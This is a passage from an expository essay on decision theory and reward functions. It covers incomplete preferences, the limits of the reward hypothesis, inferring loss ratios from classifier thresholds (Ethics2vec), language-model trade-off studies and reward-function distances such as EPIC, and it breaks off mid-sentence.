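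*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes such a case, a catastrophe so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose again that someone prefers an apple to a banana. Continuity requires some gamble between the apple and the catastrophe to be exactly as good as the banana. But any gamble with a chance of catastrophe is worse than the banana, and a gamble with no such chance is just the apple, which is better than the banana. No gamble is exactly as good as the banana, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply.

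Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that lists of utilities can represent preferences that violate only continuity. We compare two lists by their first entries, then by their second entries if the first are equal, and so on. Benavoli and colleagues propose such lists for systems that must obey a shutdown command.

Probably few people have preferences of this kind. Someone who gave safety strict priority would never drive to a shop for better coffee, since the drive slightly raises the chance of death. A designer who wants strict priority can often imitate it with a large penalty. Suppose that safe outcomes are worth between 0 and 10 and that the probabilities of catastrophe under any two options are either equal or at least one in a million apart. A penalty of more than 10 million for the catastrophe then produces the same ranking as strict priority. But the designer has to know both limits in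 advance, and the imitation fails if a smaller difference in probability arises.

### Several utility functions for one person

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, as quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

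Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of gambles that doesn't assume a person can rank every pair of options. As in the recipe above, his single utility function gives a preferred option a higher score, but a higher score doesn't imply a preference. The drawback is that nobody can tell from the function which options the person has left unranked.

A set of utility functions preserves that information, as the set of weightings did for Lisbon and Barcelona. The table shows two utility functions for Sartre's student, with invented numbers. One gives more weight to his mother and the other to the war.

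| Option | Utility with more weight on his mother | Utility with more weight on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 4 |
| Join | 4 | 9 |
| Join with training | 5 | 10 |

As with the two cities, one option is better than another only if it scores higher every time. Joining with the training is therefore better than joining without it, and staying can't be ranked against either.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version for gambles in 2004. If preferences are transitive and meet independence and a suitable form of continuity, then even if they are incomplete, there is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Leonetti shows that a similar theorem for gambles that each have finitely many possible outcomes holds exactly when one can list all the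 outcomes that any gamble could have.

The theorem describes the student's hesitation and also makes predictions that an experimenter could in principle test. Suppose he is offered a gamble in which he joins with training nine times out of ten and otherwise stays. Its expected utilities are 5.5 and 9.4, both higher than the 4 and 9 for joining untrained, so he prefers the gamble. If the chances are even, the expected utilities are 7.5 and 7, and he can't rank the gamble against joining untrained because only the first is higher. With these utilities, his hesitation ends when the chance of joining with training reaches five in six.

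However, a person's preferences don't fully determine the set of utility functions, or even how many it contains. We could add a third column with the average of the other two, and no preference would change, because the average ranks two options the same way whenever both original columns do. The theorem fixes the set only up to such additions and changes of unit and zero point. This is a further reason not to treat Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees of "almost better" as measurements.

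In a correction to his earlier paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of its theorems was false as stated, though it held if a finite number of linear functions defined the preference order.

Machines can learn more than one utility function. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person who had two and could select several options from a menu when the utilities did not single out one. From 100 such choices among 60 options, their program recovered both curves, again only up to changes that preserve order. This was an easy test, because the person was simulated and had exactly as many utilities as the program was set up to find.

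Even with the correct set, there is no single distance between unranked options. In the table, staying is 6 points better than joining in one column and 5 points worse in the other. We could average the columns to get one number, but we would have to decide how much each column counts, which the student couldn't do.

### What one reward number can express

Many AI researchers train systems with a single reward. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. To determine exactly when this is true, Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over those histories. They then asked when a reward that depends only on the system's latest experience could reproduce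 those preferences.

They proved that a suitable reward function exists if and only if preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth about time. The fifth requires that putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that experience. A factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Evidence that people often choose irrationally doesn't refute the hypothesis, they argue, because a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

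Since completeness is one of the conditions, no reward function can leave two histories unranked. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a reward can encode only goals that reject both incomparability and incommensurability. They are right about incomparability, but incommensurability is less clear. One of their examples is a walk on the beach and breakfast, which seem to have no common measure. Someone could rank every walk, every breakfast and every gamble between them, yet deny that the two experiences contain different amounts of one thing. The utility scale would then measure only the person's preferences. Still, the person would have accepted a rate of exchange in practice, which many people who call values incommensurable want to avoid.

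Independence rules out some goals that look reasonable. Suppose a system allocates buses between two districts, and its designer wants the lower of the two districts' average service levels to be as high as possible. Plan A gives the districts service levels of 3 and 0, and plan B gives them 0 and 3. The plans are equally good by this standard, since the worse-served district gets 0 under each. Independence requires a coin toss between A and B to be no better than B. But the toss gives each district 1.5 on average, so the designer prefers it.

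The designer could respond that independence is the wrong requirement. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin may be fairer than favouring one person outright, even if the two outcomes are equally good. Anyone who agrees with him has a coherent goal that no single reward of this kind can express.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result about goals that combine several rewards. If a single reward function can rank policies the same way such a goal does, some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward function therefore cannot represent lexicographic priority, the designer's standard for the buses, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

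The result applies to the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that if the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They require a full ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. This seems right for engineering, but the theorem therefore doesn't show that a system trained on one reward must behave badly.

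*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a stronger claim about minimum requirements. It argues that no single reward maximised in expectation can represent a goal such as an animal's need to keep its blood sugar and temperature within lethal limits. This claim is too strong, because a reward of 1 for staying within the limits and 0 for leaving them treats all safe states alike, and maximising it maximises the chance of survival. The claim is more plausible for requirements on averages. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a system maximises one reward on condition that the average of another isn't negative, and this goal violates both independence and continuity.

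Other failures have little to do with conflicts of value. A security robot might pass two gates every night and have to leave exactly one open. Its reward at each gate depends only on what it does there. The total rewards for the two acceptable plans, opening only the first gate and opening only the second, add up to the rewards for opening and for shutting each gate, counted once each. So do the totals for the two unacceptable plans, opening both gates and opening neither. The two sums are equal, so the acceptable plans can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

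The problem disappears if the reward at the second gate can depend on what the robot did at the first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks have this problem. It also gave efficient algorithms that check whether a memoryless reward can capture a given task and construct one if it can.

A reward learned from many people may also fail because majority preferences can form a cycle. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), two-thirds of the pooled judgments favour the first of three responses over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first. No reward can match all three majorities, because the first response would have to score higher than itself. The cycle can arise even if every judge is consistent, as when a third of them rank the responses 1, 2,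 3, another third 2, 3, 1 and the rest 3, 1, 2. Majority counts don't measure how strongly each judge prefers one response to another. Adding up the judges' utilities would avoid the cycle, but only if those utilities were in the same unit.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning apart from the preferences it helps to represent. This causes no trouble for one person, since changing the unit and zero point leaves every preference the same. But if we multiply only one of two people's utilities by 10, the numbers still represent both people's preferences, while the option with the highest total may change.

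The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics had no way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. People's choices show how each of them ranks options, and introspection reveals only one's own mind. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but thought these were value judgments.

John Harsanyi offered a partial answer in 1955. Skalse and Abate, who proved a related theorem about rewards, summarise his argument. It assumes that each member of a group has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and that the group has one too. It also assumes that whenever two gambles give every member the same expected utility, they are equally good for the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Diamond aimed his objection about coin tosses at this argument, which requires the group's preferences to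 satisfy independence.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that there are weights but doesn't supply them. Harsanyi thought people could find them by imagining themselves in somebody else's position, with that person's tastes, and asking how good it would be. Most of us do this when we decide which of two friends needs our help more. But two sincere people may imagine the same life and disagree about how good it is, and the theorem provides no way to decide between them.

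Anyone who builds a system for more than one user has to weight the users' preferences somehow, and a common shortcut is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale. Suppose a household assistant picks one film for Ana and Ben. Ana loves the first film and hardly cares about the others. Ben likes the second and third equally and has no interest in the first or fourth. The table shows their utilities, scaled so that each person's worst film gets 0 and best film gets 1, followed by two totals.

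| Film | Ana | Ben | Total, range 0 to 1 | Total, unit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Second | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the assistant adds the utilities as they stand, the second film wins by 1.05 to 1. The last column uses another standard method, which gives each person's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The assistant divides Ana's utilities by their standard deviation, about 0.43, and Ben's by his, 0.5. (Subtracting the averages as well would lower every total by the same amount.) Ana's utilities now count for more, because her liking for a single film gives them the smaller spread. The first film now wins by about 2.35 to 2.12, although neither person's preferences have changed.

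Both methods treat people equally in some sense. Scaling by range assumes that the difference between the best and worst film matters as much to Ana as to Ben. Scaling by variance assumes that the typical spread across films matters equally to both. Their preferences are the same whichever assumption we adopt, so we can't use them to check either one.

The methods' results also depend on films that nobody would pick. The third film is no better than the second for either person, but if the assistant removes it and scales by variance again, the second film beats the first by about 2.23 to 2.17, reversing the result. Scaling by range has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant adds a fifth film that Ana rates 0 and Ben hates, rating it −1 on his present scale. After rescaling, Ben gives the first film 0.5 and the second film 1, so Ben loses and the first film wins by 1.5 to 1.05.

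Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that comparisons between people can be partial. We can conclude that burning Rome did more harm than good without an exact exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and other Romans' suffering. Sen allowed a range of weights and ranked one option above another only if its total was higher throughout the range. On this approach, if one unit of Ana's scaled utility could be worth anything from half to twice a unit of Ben's, the second film ranks above the third and fourth, but the first and second are unranked. The first ranks highest only if Ana's unit is worth more than about 1.05 of Ben's throughout the range.

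Like the preferences of Sartre's student, the result ranks one option above another only when all the admissible numbers agree. It is the most cautious of these answers, but somebody still has to choose the household's film and say where the range of weights comes from.

A person and a machine are in the same position as Ana and Ben. If a reward model gives an answer 7 and a user's utility for it is also 7, the match means nothing, because the two numbers share neither a unit nor a zero point. Researchers therefore often design distances between reward functions to ignore unit and zero point. Checking whether the model gives a higher score to the answer the user prefers doesn't require converting one scale to the other.

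## Reading trade-offs off a machine's decisions

The buyer of a self-driving car can watch it brake, but usually doesn't know what losses its designers assigned to hitting a pedestrian and to stopping for a plastic bag. Bontempi's Ethics2vec tries to recover the ratio of those losses from the car's decisions. It assumes that the car's strategy is the best one for some ratio, then works out that ratio.

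### From a threshold to a ratio of losses

Suppose the car gives every object ahead a score, which tends to be higher for pedestrians, and brakes if the score reaches a threshold. It can err by stopping needlessly (a false positive) or by missing a pedestrian (a false negative). Lowering the threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more needless stops.

In this invented example, the scores of harmless objects and of pedestrians each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless objects and 2 for pedestrians. The table shows how three thresholds would perform.

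| Threshold | Pedestrians the car brakes for | Harmless objects the car brakes for |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 99.4% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |

The middle column gives the true positive rate and the last column the false positive rate. If we plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, we get the *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve. Its slope at a threshold is how much the true positive rate rises per unit rise in the false positive rate when we lower the threshold slightly.

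Let *F* be the loss from a needless stop, *M* the loss from a missed pedestrian, and *p* the share of objects that are pedestrians. Writing FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates, the average loss per object is

*F* × (1 − *p*) × FPR + *M* × *p* × (1 − TPR).

Now lower the threshold by a tiny amount, so that the false positive rate rises by *a* and the true positive rate by *b*. The extra needless stops add *F*(1 − *p*)*a* to the average loss, and the extra detections remove *Mpb* from it. If the threshold was already the best one, these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise a small move in one direction would reduce the loss. Therefore

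*F*/*M* = (*b*/*a*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The slope of the ROC curve is *b*/*a*, so the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative equals *b*/*a* times the ratio of positive to negative cases.

At a threshold of 0.5 the slope is about 0.37. If 1 per cent of objects are pedestrians, the loss ratio is 0.37 × 1/99, so one missed pedestrian counts as much as about 269 needless stops. If 10 per cent are, it counts as much as about 24.

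The first result is easier to understand as a probability. When 1 per cent of objects are pedestrians, an object that scores exactly 0.5 has about one chance in 270 of being a pedestrian. Braking at that probability but no lower means accepting 269 needless stops for each pedestrian spared. Braking whenever the probability exceeds 5 per cent equates one missed pedestrian with 19 needless stops.

De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, credit the slope condition to work on medical tests by Metz in 1978 and Pepe in 2003. Statisticians normally start by deciding how much weight to give each of the two errors, then calculate the best cutoff. The choice of weights is subjective and people disagree about it, so statisticians commonly draw the whole curve instead, according to *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019).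 Bontempi calculates the weights from the cutoff, so nobody has to agree on them first.

Bontempi's main illustration is a car trained over millions of kilometres in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely, that is then used in the crowded centre of Naples. He concludes that an Italian driver who accepts its driving style implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the American designers intended. Our example reproduces this if pedestrians make up 1 per cent of objects in Arizona and 10 per cent in Naples, and if pedestrians and harmless objects each have the same distribution of scores in both places. With the threshold still at 0.5, the implied value of a missed pedestrian falls from 269 needless stops to 24. To keep it at 269, the car would need a threshold of about −0.7 in Naples, and would then brake for three-quarters of all harmless objects.

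### What a user would have to observe

*Ethics2vec* uses only simulated data. In the first of its two experiments, Bontempi created 20 agents that each choose between two actions. He gave each agent a different loss ratio and set its threshold to minimise the average loss. A simulated user then estimated the ratios from a test set, assuming that the scores were normally distributed. Bontempi reports that this recovered the ratios.

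The experiment confirms that the algebra works in reverse. It doesn't test the assumption that a machine's threshold is optimal, because the thresholds were chosen to be optimal.

According to the paper, the user's test set contains the inputs, the agent's actions and the correct actions. These are not enough to determine the trade-off. The user can calculate from them that the car brakes for 93.3 per cent of pedestrians and 30.9 per cent of harmless objects. This fixes one point on the ROC curve, but many curves with different slopes pass through that point. If pedestrians' scores have the same spread as those of harmless objects, the slope there is 0.37. If they have twice the spread, it is 0.18, and if they have half, it is 0.74. If 1 per cent of the objects are pedestrians, these slopes imply that one missed pedestrian counts as much as 269, 538 or 135 needless stops, respectively. To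 tell these cases apart, the user needs either the scores or the ability to change the threshold and observe the results. The method is meant for black boxes, which may not provide either.

The paper's formula for normal scores also contains an error. It divides one normal density by another but leaves out the ratio of the two spreads, so it is correct only when the spreads are equal. It would give a slope of 0.37 in all three cases.

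Reading off the trade-off also requires knowing the share of positive cases where the machine will operate. De Paula and colleagues warn against taking this share from a sample, since researchers often recruit sick and healthy people in whatever numbers suit the study. If half the objects in the user's test set were pedestrians, and the user assumed the same share on the road, a missed pedestrian would seem to count for less than three needless stops.

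### What the vector leaves out

Ethics2vec represents each agent by two numbers, the rates at which its true and false positive rates change as the threshold rises. For the car these are about −0.13 and −0.35. Bontempi plots his 20 agents this way and finds that those with a low loss for false positives lie towards the top left of the diagram and those with a high loss towards the bottom right. (This fits the sizes of the two numbers, without their minus signs.)

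Suppose an engineer multiplies every score and the threshold by 10. The car brakes when it did before, but its vector shrinks to about (−0.013, −0.035), because each unit of score now covers a tenth of the old distance. The same strategy therefore appears in two places in the diagram. Only the vector's direction is independent of the units, so the distance between two agents' vectors does not reliably measure how far apart their values are. This is a serious gap, because Bontempi holds that alignment requires a metric.

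Even the direction is incomplete, because the vector doesn't include the share of positive cases. The car has the same vector in Arizona and Naples, but the implied value of a missed pedestrian differs by a factor of 11 between the two places.

For two kinds of error, we can avoid both problems by comparing the loss ratios directly instead of using the vector. We can define the distance as the logarithm of the factor by which two ratios differ. This is a pseudometric on machines, since two cars that differ in how well they see could have the same ratio and so be at distance zero. It also measures only one trade-off, whereas researchers have designed other distances that compare whole reward functions.

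### A ratio for every threshold

Ethics2vec would produce a loss ratio even if an engineer had picked the car's threshold at random. The calculation only requires both error rates to change at the threshold, and they do at almost any threshold. A ratio therefore isn't evidence that a machine makes a trade-off, and the method can't be used to identify machines that make none.

Thresholds are rarely set at random, but many are set by convention. In medicine the most widely used criterion is the Youden index, which selects the cutoff with the highest sum of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of healthy people whom the test clears). At that cutoff the slope is 1. If a laboratory uses it where 1 per cent of patients are ill, Ethics2vec implies that one missed case counts as 99 false alarms. Where 10 per cent are ill, the same cutoff implies a figure of 9. Perhaps nobody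 at the laboratory considered how serious one error is relative to the other. De Paula and colleagues criticise the index because it implicitly treats the two errors as equally serious and the disease as present in half of patients.

The ratio implied by a threshold describes the designer's values only if the designer chose the threshold by comparing losses. A designer who required the car to detect 93.3 per cent of pedestrians everywhere would produce the same ratios, 269 in Arizona and 24 in Naples, but it would be odd to say that this designer values pedestrians less in Naples. Bontempi argues that the laboratory weighs the errors whether it thinks about them or not, which is true in the sense that a different threshold would have different consequences.

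The designer may also accept a range of ratios, like the traveller who can't rank Lisbon against Barcelona and has a set of weightings. A designer who thinks any ratio between 50 and 500 is reasonable must still enter one threshold, and Ethics2vec will return a single number.

### What accepting a machine shows

Bontempi's second assumption is that if a person endorses a machine's decisions, those decisions must also be optimal under some weighted sum of that person's own criteria. This doesn't follow, because people accept machines that they consider better than the available alternatives, or that they know too little about to reject.

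The three thresholds in the table show how much less an acceptance can reveal. Suppose a driver in Naples, where 10 per cent of objects are pedestrians, can buy a car with a threshold of 0.5 or one with a threshold of 1.5. The first car's average loss is lower if a missed pedestrian counts as more than 9 needless stops. Choosing that car shows, at most, that she counts a missed pedestrian as more than 9 needless stops, with no upper limit on that figure. If she could also have bought a car with a threshold of −0.5 and didn't, her figure is below about 57. We can narrow the range to between 9 and about 57 only because we know which cars she turned down.

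If the most cautious car were not for sale, a driver who shares the American designers' figure of 269 would buy the car with the threshold of 0.5 as readily as a driver whose figure is 24. In buying it, she doesn't give human life a lower weight than the designers intended. She may think the car far too reckless for Naples, but less reckless than the other one.

Researchers who study travel have the same problem with human choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer preferences from the routes and activities people choose, notes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions, including what options and information people had. If the analyst leaves something out, they can mistake its effect for a preference, for example by inferring that a commuter with no bus service dislikes buses.

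### Constant weights across many decisions

Any single threshold is consistent with some loss ratio, but decisions made in different conditions can imply different ratios. Suppose the car's sensors work less well at night, and pedestrians' scores have a mean of 1 instead of 2. If the threshold stays at 0.5 and 1 per cent of objects are pedestrians, the slope rises to 1, and a missed pedestrian counts as much as 99 needless stops instead of 269. To keep the ratio at 269, the car would have to lower its threshold to −0.5 after dark and brake for 69 per cent of harmless objects. Constant losses require the car to brake at the same probability of a pedestrian in all conditions. A user who has the scores can check whether it does. If it doesn't, the car isn't minimising a single average loss with fixed weights.

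Bontempi extends his method to machines that choose from a continuous range, such as a car's speed. The user lists the risks that matter, such as an accident, a late arrival, discomfort or a fine. At each moment, the method calculates how much a slightly higher speed would change each risk, and these rates form the vector for that moment. He reasons that if the car minimises a weighted sum of the risks, the weighted rates must add up to zero over the whole trip (equation 16).

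With only two risks, the equation determines the ratio of their weights. Suppose that in the first hour, each extra kilometre per hour adds 1 in a million to the risk of an accident and subtracts 10 in a million from the risk of being late. In the second hour, it adds 4 and subtracts 8. The totals are 5 and 18, so an accident must count as 3.6 times as bad as being late (18/5).

Equation 17, the paper's next, should state this result but appears to contain a mistake. It divides the two rates at each moment and then adds the quotients, whereas equation 16 requires adding up each rate first and then dividing the totals. In the example, equation 17 gives 10 + 2 = 12 instead of 3.6. Averaging the quotients wouldn't fix this, since their average is 6. Even if the rates never changed, equation 17 would give the correct answer multiplied by the number of time steps.

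Equation 16 is itself too weak, because the speeds aren't optimal under the weights it infers from them. With a weight ratio of 3.6, the car could reduce its total loss by driving faster in the first hour, when extra speed causes fewer accidents, and slower in the second. For constant weights to make every speed optimal, the quotient would have to be the same at every moment, and here it falls from 10 to 2. (Like equation 16, this argument ignores that speed in the first hour changes how far the car still has to go in the second.) The equation also leaves more undetermined when there are more risks. For example, four risks have three independent weight ratios, and one equation leaves two of them free.

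In his second simulation, Bontempi applied the method to 10 rules for controlling the speed of a car that has four hours to travel 250 kilometres. The accident risk depended only on speed, and the risk of being late depended on the time and the estimated time remaining. He assumed that both probabilities were known. In his diagram, the most aggressive rules lie at the top right, where a large increase in accident risk brings a small reduction in lateness, and the most careful ones lie at the bottom left. The slip in equation 17 doesn't affect the diagram, because it plots the average of each rate separately. But Bontempi didn't derive the 10 rules from known weights, so there are no correct answers to compare the estimates with. The experiment shows that the method can distinguish fast driving from slow driving, which could also be done by measuring speed directly.

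### Good options that no weights select

Some sensible strategies are not optimal under any weights. Suppose that one speed rule scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, a second scores 0 for safety and 10 for punctuality, and a third scores 4 for both. The third rule is Pareto-optimal, since each of the others is worse on one criterion. But if the two weights add up to 1, the third rule's weighted sum is always 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. No weighted sum therefore selects the third rule, although a passenger who wants at least a tolerable result on both criteria would choose it. An observer who assumes that the passenger is maximizing a weighted sum will misinterpret that choice.

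ROC curves can have the same feature. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) explains that if a string is stretched tightly over the top of the curve, the points it touches are those with the lowest loss for some costs. A threshold where the curve sags below the string is not the best one for any costs, but it can still be Pareto-optimal among the thresholds, because any other threshold means either more needless stops or more missed pedestrians.

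Ethics2vec still assigns such a threshold a loss ratio, because the curve has a slope there. Suppose pedestrians' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and the car brakes at −1. The slope is 0.5, so if 1 per cent of cases are pedestrians, the method infers that a missed pedestrian counts as 198 needless stops. At that ratio, however, moving the threshold slightly in either direction would lower the average loss.

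De Paula and colleagues point out that, in general, the slope condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal cutoff. It is sufficient if the evidence for a positive case grows steadily with the score, as it does for normally distributed scores with equal spreads, and the score's range extends far enough in both directions. A careful user would check both conditions before trusting the ratio.

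### Trade-offs in language models

Other researchers have inferred trade-offs from real systems. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, for 240 pairs of rooms. The rooms differed in price and in six other features, such as the view and access to the hotel's club. They used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature affected the choices. Dividing a feature's effect by that of price gives the amount the language model would effectively pay for the feature.

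Without any information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B would pay about HK$1,874 a night for club access, GPT-4o HK$1,349 and Gemini 3.1 Pro HK$849. Human guests in an earlier study would pay HK$437. The length of the descriptions in the prompt explains part of these apparent differences in values. The prompt described the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails, and when the experimenters deleted that description, Llama's figure fell to HK$864. When they added a passage about the harbour view's boats and sunsets, the amount Gemini would pay for the view almost doubled, and the amounts for the other two models more than quadrupled.

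One advantage of the hotel method over a single threshold is that it can fail visibly. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time, so the experimenters could not estimate a trade-off. When the user was a business traveller who had chosen expensive rooms before, Gemini's choices implied a preference for higher prices. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method rather than a finding about the model. They also excluded several smaller models, some of which picked whichever room came first.

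Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but adding a third, plainly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. A ratio of losses depends on the strength of preferences as well as their order, so a ratio inferred from one set of options may not hold for another.

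In the same study, Buchanan and Foster got a more encouraging result when they trained an openly available model towards risk attitudes they had chosen in advance. The model's choices then closely matched those targets. Like Bontempi's first simulation, this test had known answers, but it used a real language model. It suggests that inferred trade-offs can be accurate when somebody has deliberately given a system a stable trade-off.

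### Many rewards behind one policy

Ethics2vec belongs to a larger family of methods that includes *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually an expert's. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000, they recognised that many reward functions can explain the same policy. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*.

The simplest example is a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy is optimal. A less trivial one assigns an arbitrary number to each place on a map. Whenever a driver moves, we add the number of the place they leave to their reward and subtract the number of the place they reach. Along any route the numbers in the middle cancel, so the total change in reward depends only on the start and the destination. If those are fixed, the best route stays the same, although the reward for almost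 every step has changed. If later rewards count for less, we discount the subtracted number by the same factor. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data on an expert's behaviour in one environment can remove this ambiguity.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out an even more awkward candidate for the reward function, the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes each action. In a standard model, where an agent chooses better actions more often but not always, this function fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. It gives the agent a higher reward for actions it takes more often. This explains nothing about the agent's values, but we can't rule it out from the agent's behaviour.

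Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that when rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of features, a learner can imitate an expert by matching how much of each feature the expert accumulates. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this doesn't reveal the weights. Imitation is enough for someone who only wants a car that drives like a good driver, but not for someone who wants to know what the car would sacrifice in an unfamiliar situation. Rewards that explain the driving on every observed road equally well may favor different choices on a new one.

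Ethics2vec avoids most of the ambiguity by assuming that the criteria are fixed in advance and combined only as a weighted sum, so that with two errors a single ratio remains. That ratio still compares only differences in loss, as on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. If the designers regarded a missed child as worse than a missed adult, a single figure for "a missed pedestrian" would hide that difference.

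Any such inference also needs a model of how behaviour depends on values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of human behaviour will always be partly wrong. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often false. Learning the model and the reward together from the same data doesn't solve the problem, because a learner that prefers simple explanations will then always have degenerate solutions available, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 proof that Skalse and Abate cite.

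A user may not need a model of her own behaviour. If the driver in Naples learns that her car treats one missed pedestrian as being as bad as 24 needless stops, she can reject that number as far too low without having an exact figure of her own. She only needs to know that 24 is outside the range she would accept, not how far outside it lies.

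## What a distance between two reward functions measures

Ethics2vec compares machines on one trade-off at a time. A reward function settles many trade-offs at once, and since 2020 machine-learning researchers have proposed several distances between whole reward functions. These are meant to show engineers how far a reward function learned from human data is from the one they intended. These distances are probably the closest thing in AI research to the common space with a metric that Bontempi asks for.

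Engineers used to check a learned reward by training a system on it and watching what the system did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this can make a good reward look bad if training goes badly, or a bad reward look good if the test environment never exposes its mistakes. They propose comparing the reward functions directly. This comparison covers only the reward functions, not how a trained system behaves.

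Simply subtracting one reward function from another doesn't measure how much their rankings differ. Suppose someone values soup at 0, salad at 1 and curry at 2, written (0, 1, 2). A machine with the reward (0, 100, 200) ranks all meals, and all gambles between meals, as this person does, while one with the reward (0, −0.01, −0.02) ranks them all in reverse. The straight-line distance from the person's reward (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is 221 for the first machine and 2.3 for the second. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that we can make the distance between a reward and its own reversal as small as we like by shrinking both.

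### Removing differences that change nothing

A useful distance has to ignore differences that never affect which policy is better. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is one such difference. Another is the change in the driver's map example, where numbers attached to places cancel along any route. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 as *potential shaping*. If Φ(*s*) is the number, or potential, attached to state *s*, the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* becomes

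*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Engineers use shaping to speed up training. A delivery robot might get a reward of 10 for reaching an office and nothing before that. If the lobby has a potential of 4 and everywhere else has 0, the robot gets 4 for entering the lobby and 6 for going on to the office (ignoring the discount). The total is still 10, but the robot gets part of it earlier, for making progress toward the office.

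Gleave and colleagues called their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step, *canonicalisation*, converts each reward function into a standard form without shaping:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γ*R*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)].

E means the average, and *S*, *A* and *S′* are random states and actions drawn from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping is added to *R* and *m* is the average potential, the four terms change by γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), γ²*m* − γΦ(*s′*), Φ(*s*) − γ*m* and γ*m* − γ²*m*. These changes add up to zero, so rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form.

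EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, meaning steps from one state to another. A correlation is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, whatever their units. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones and is about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. EPIC is a pseudometric.

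EPIC's random steps include some that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data covers such a step, so the value a learned reward function gives it is arbitrary, yet EPIC includes that value in its averages. Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps EPIC's formula but takes the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. This removes most impossible steps but not all, because the last term still combines a state that follows from *s* with one that follows from *s′*.

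### Bounds on the cost of a wrong reward

Regret measures how much worse, by the true reward, a system does than it could have done. Gleave and colleagues proved that if a system follows the best policy for reward *B* when the true reward is *A*, its regret is at most

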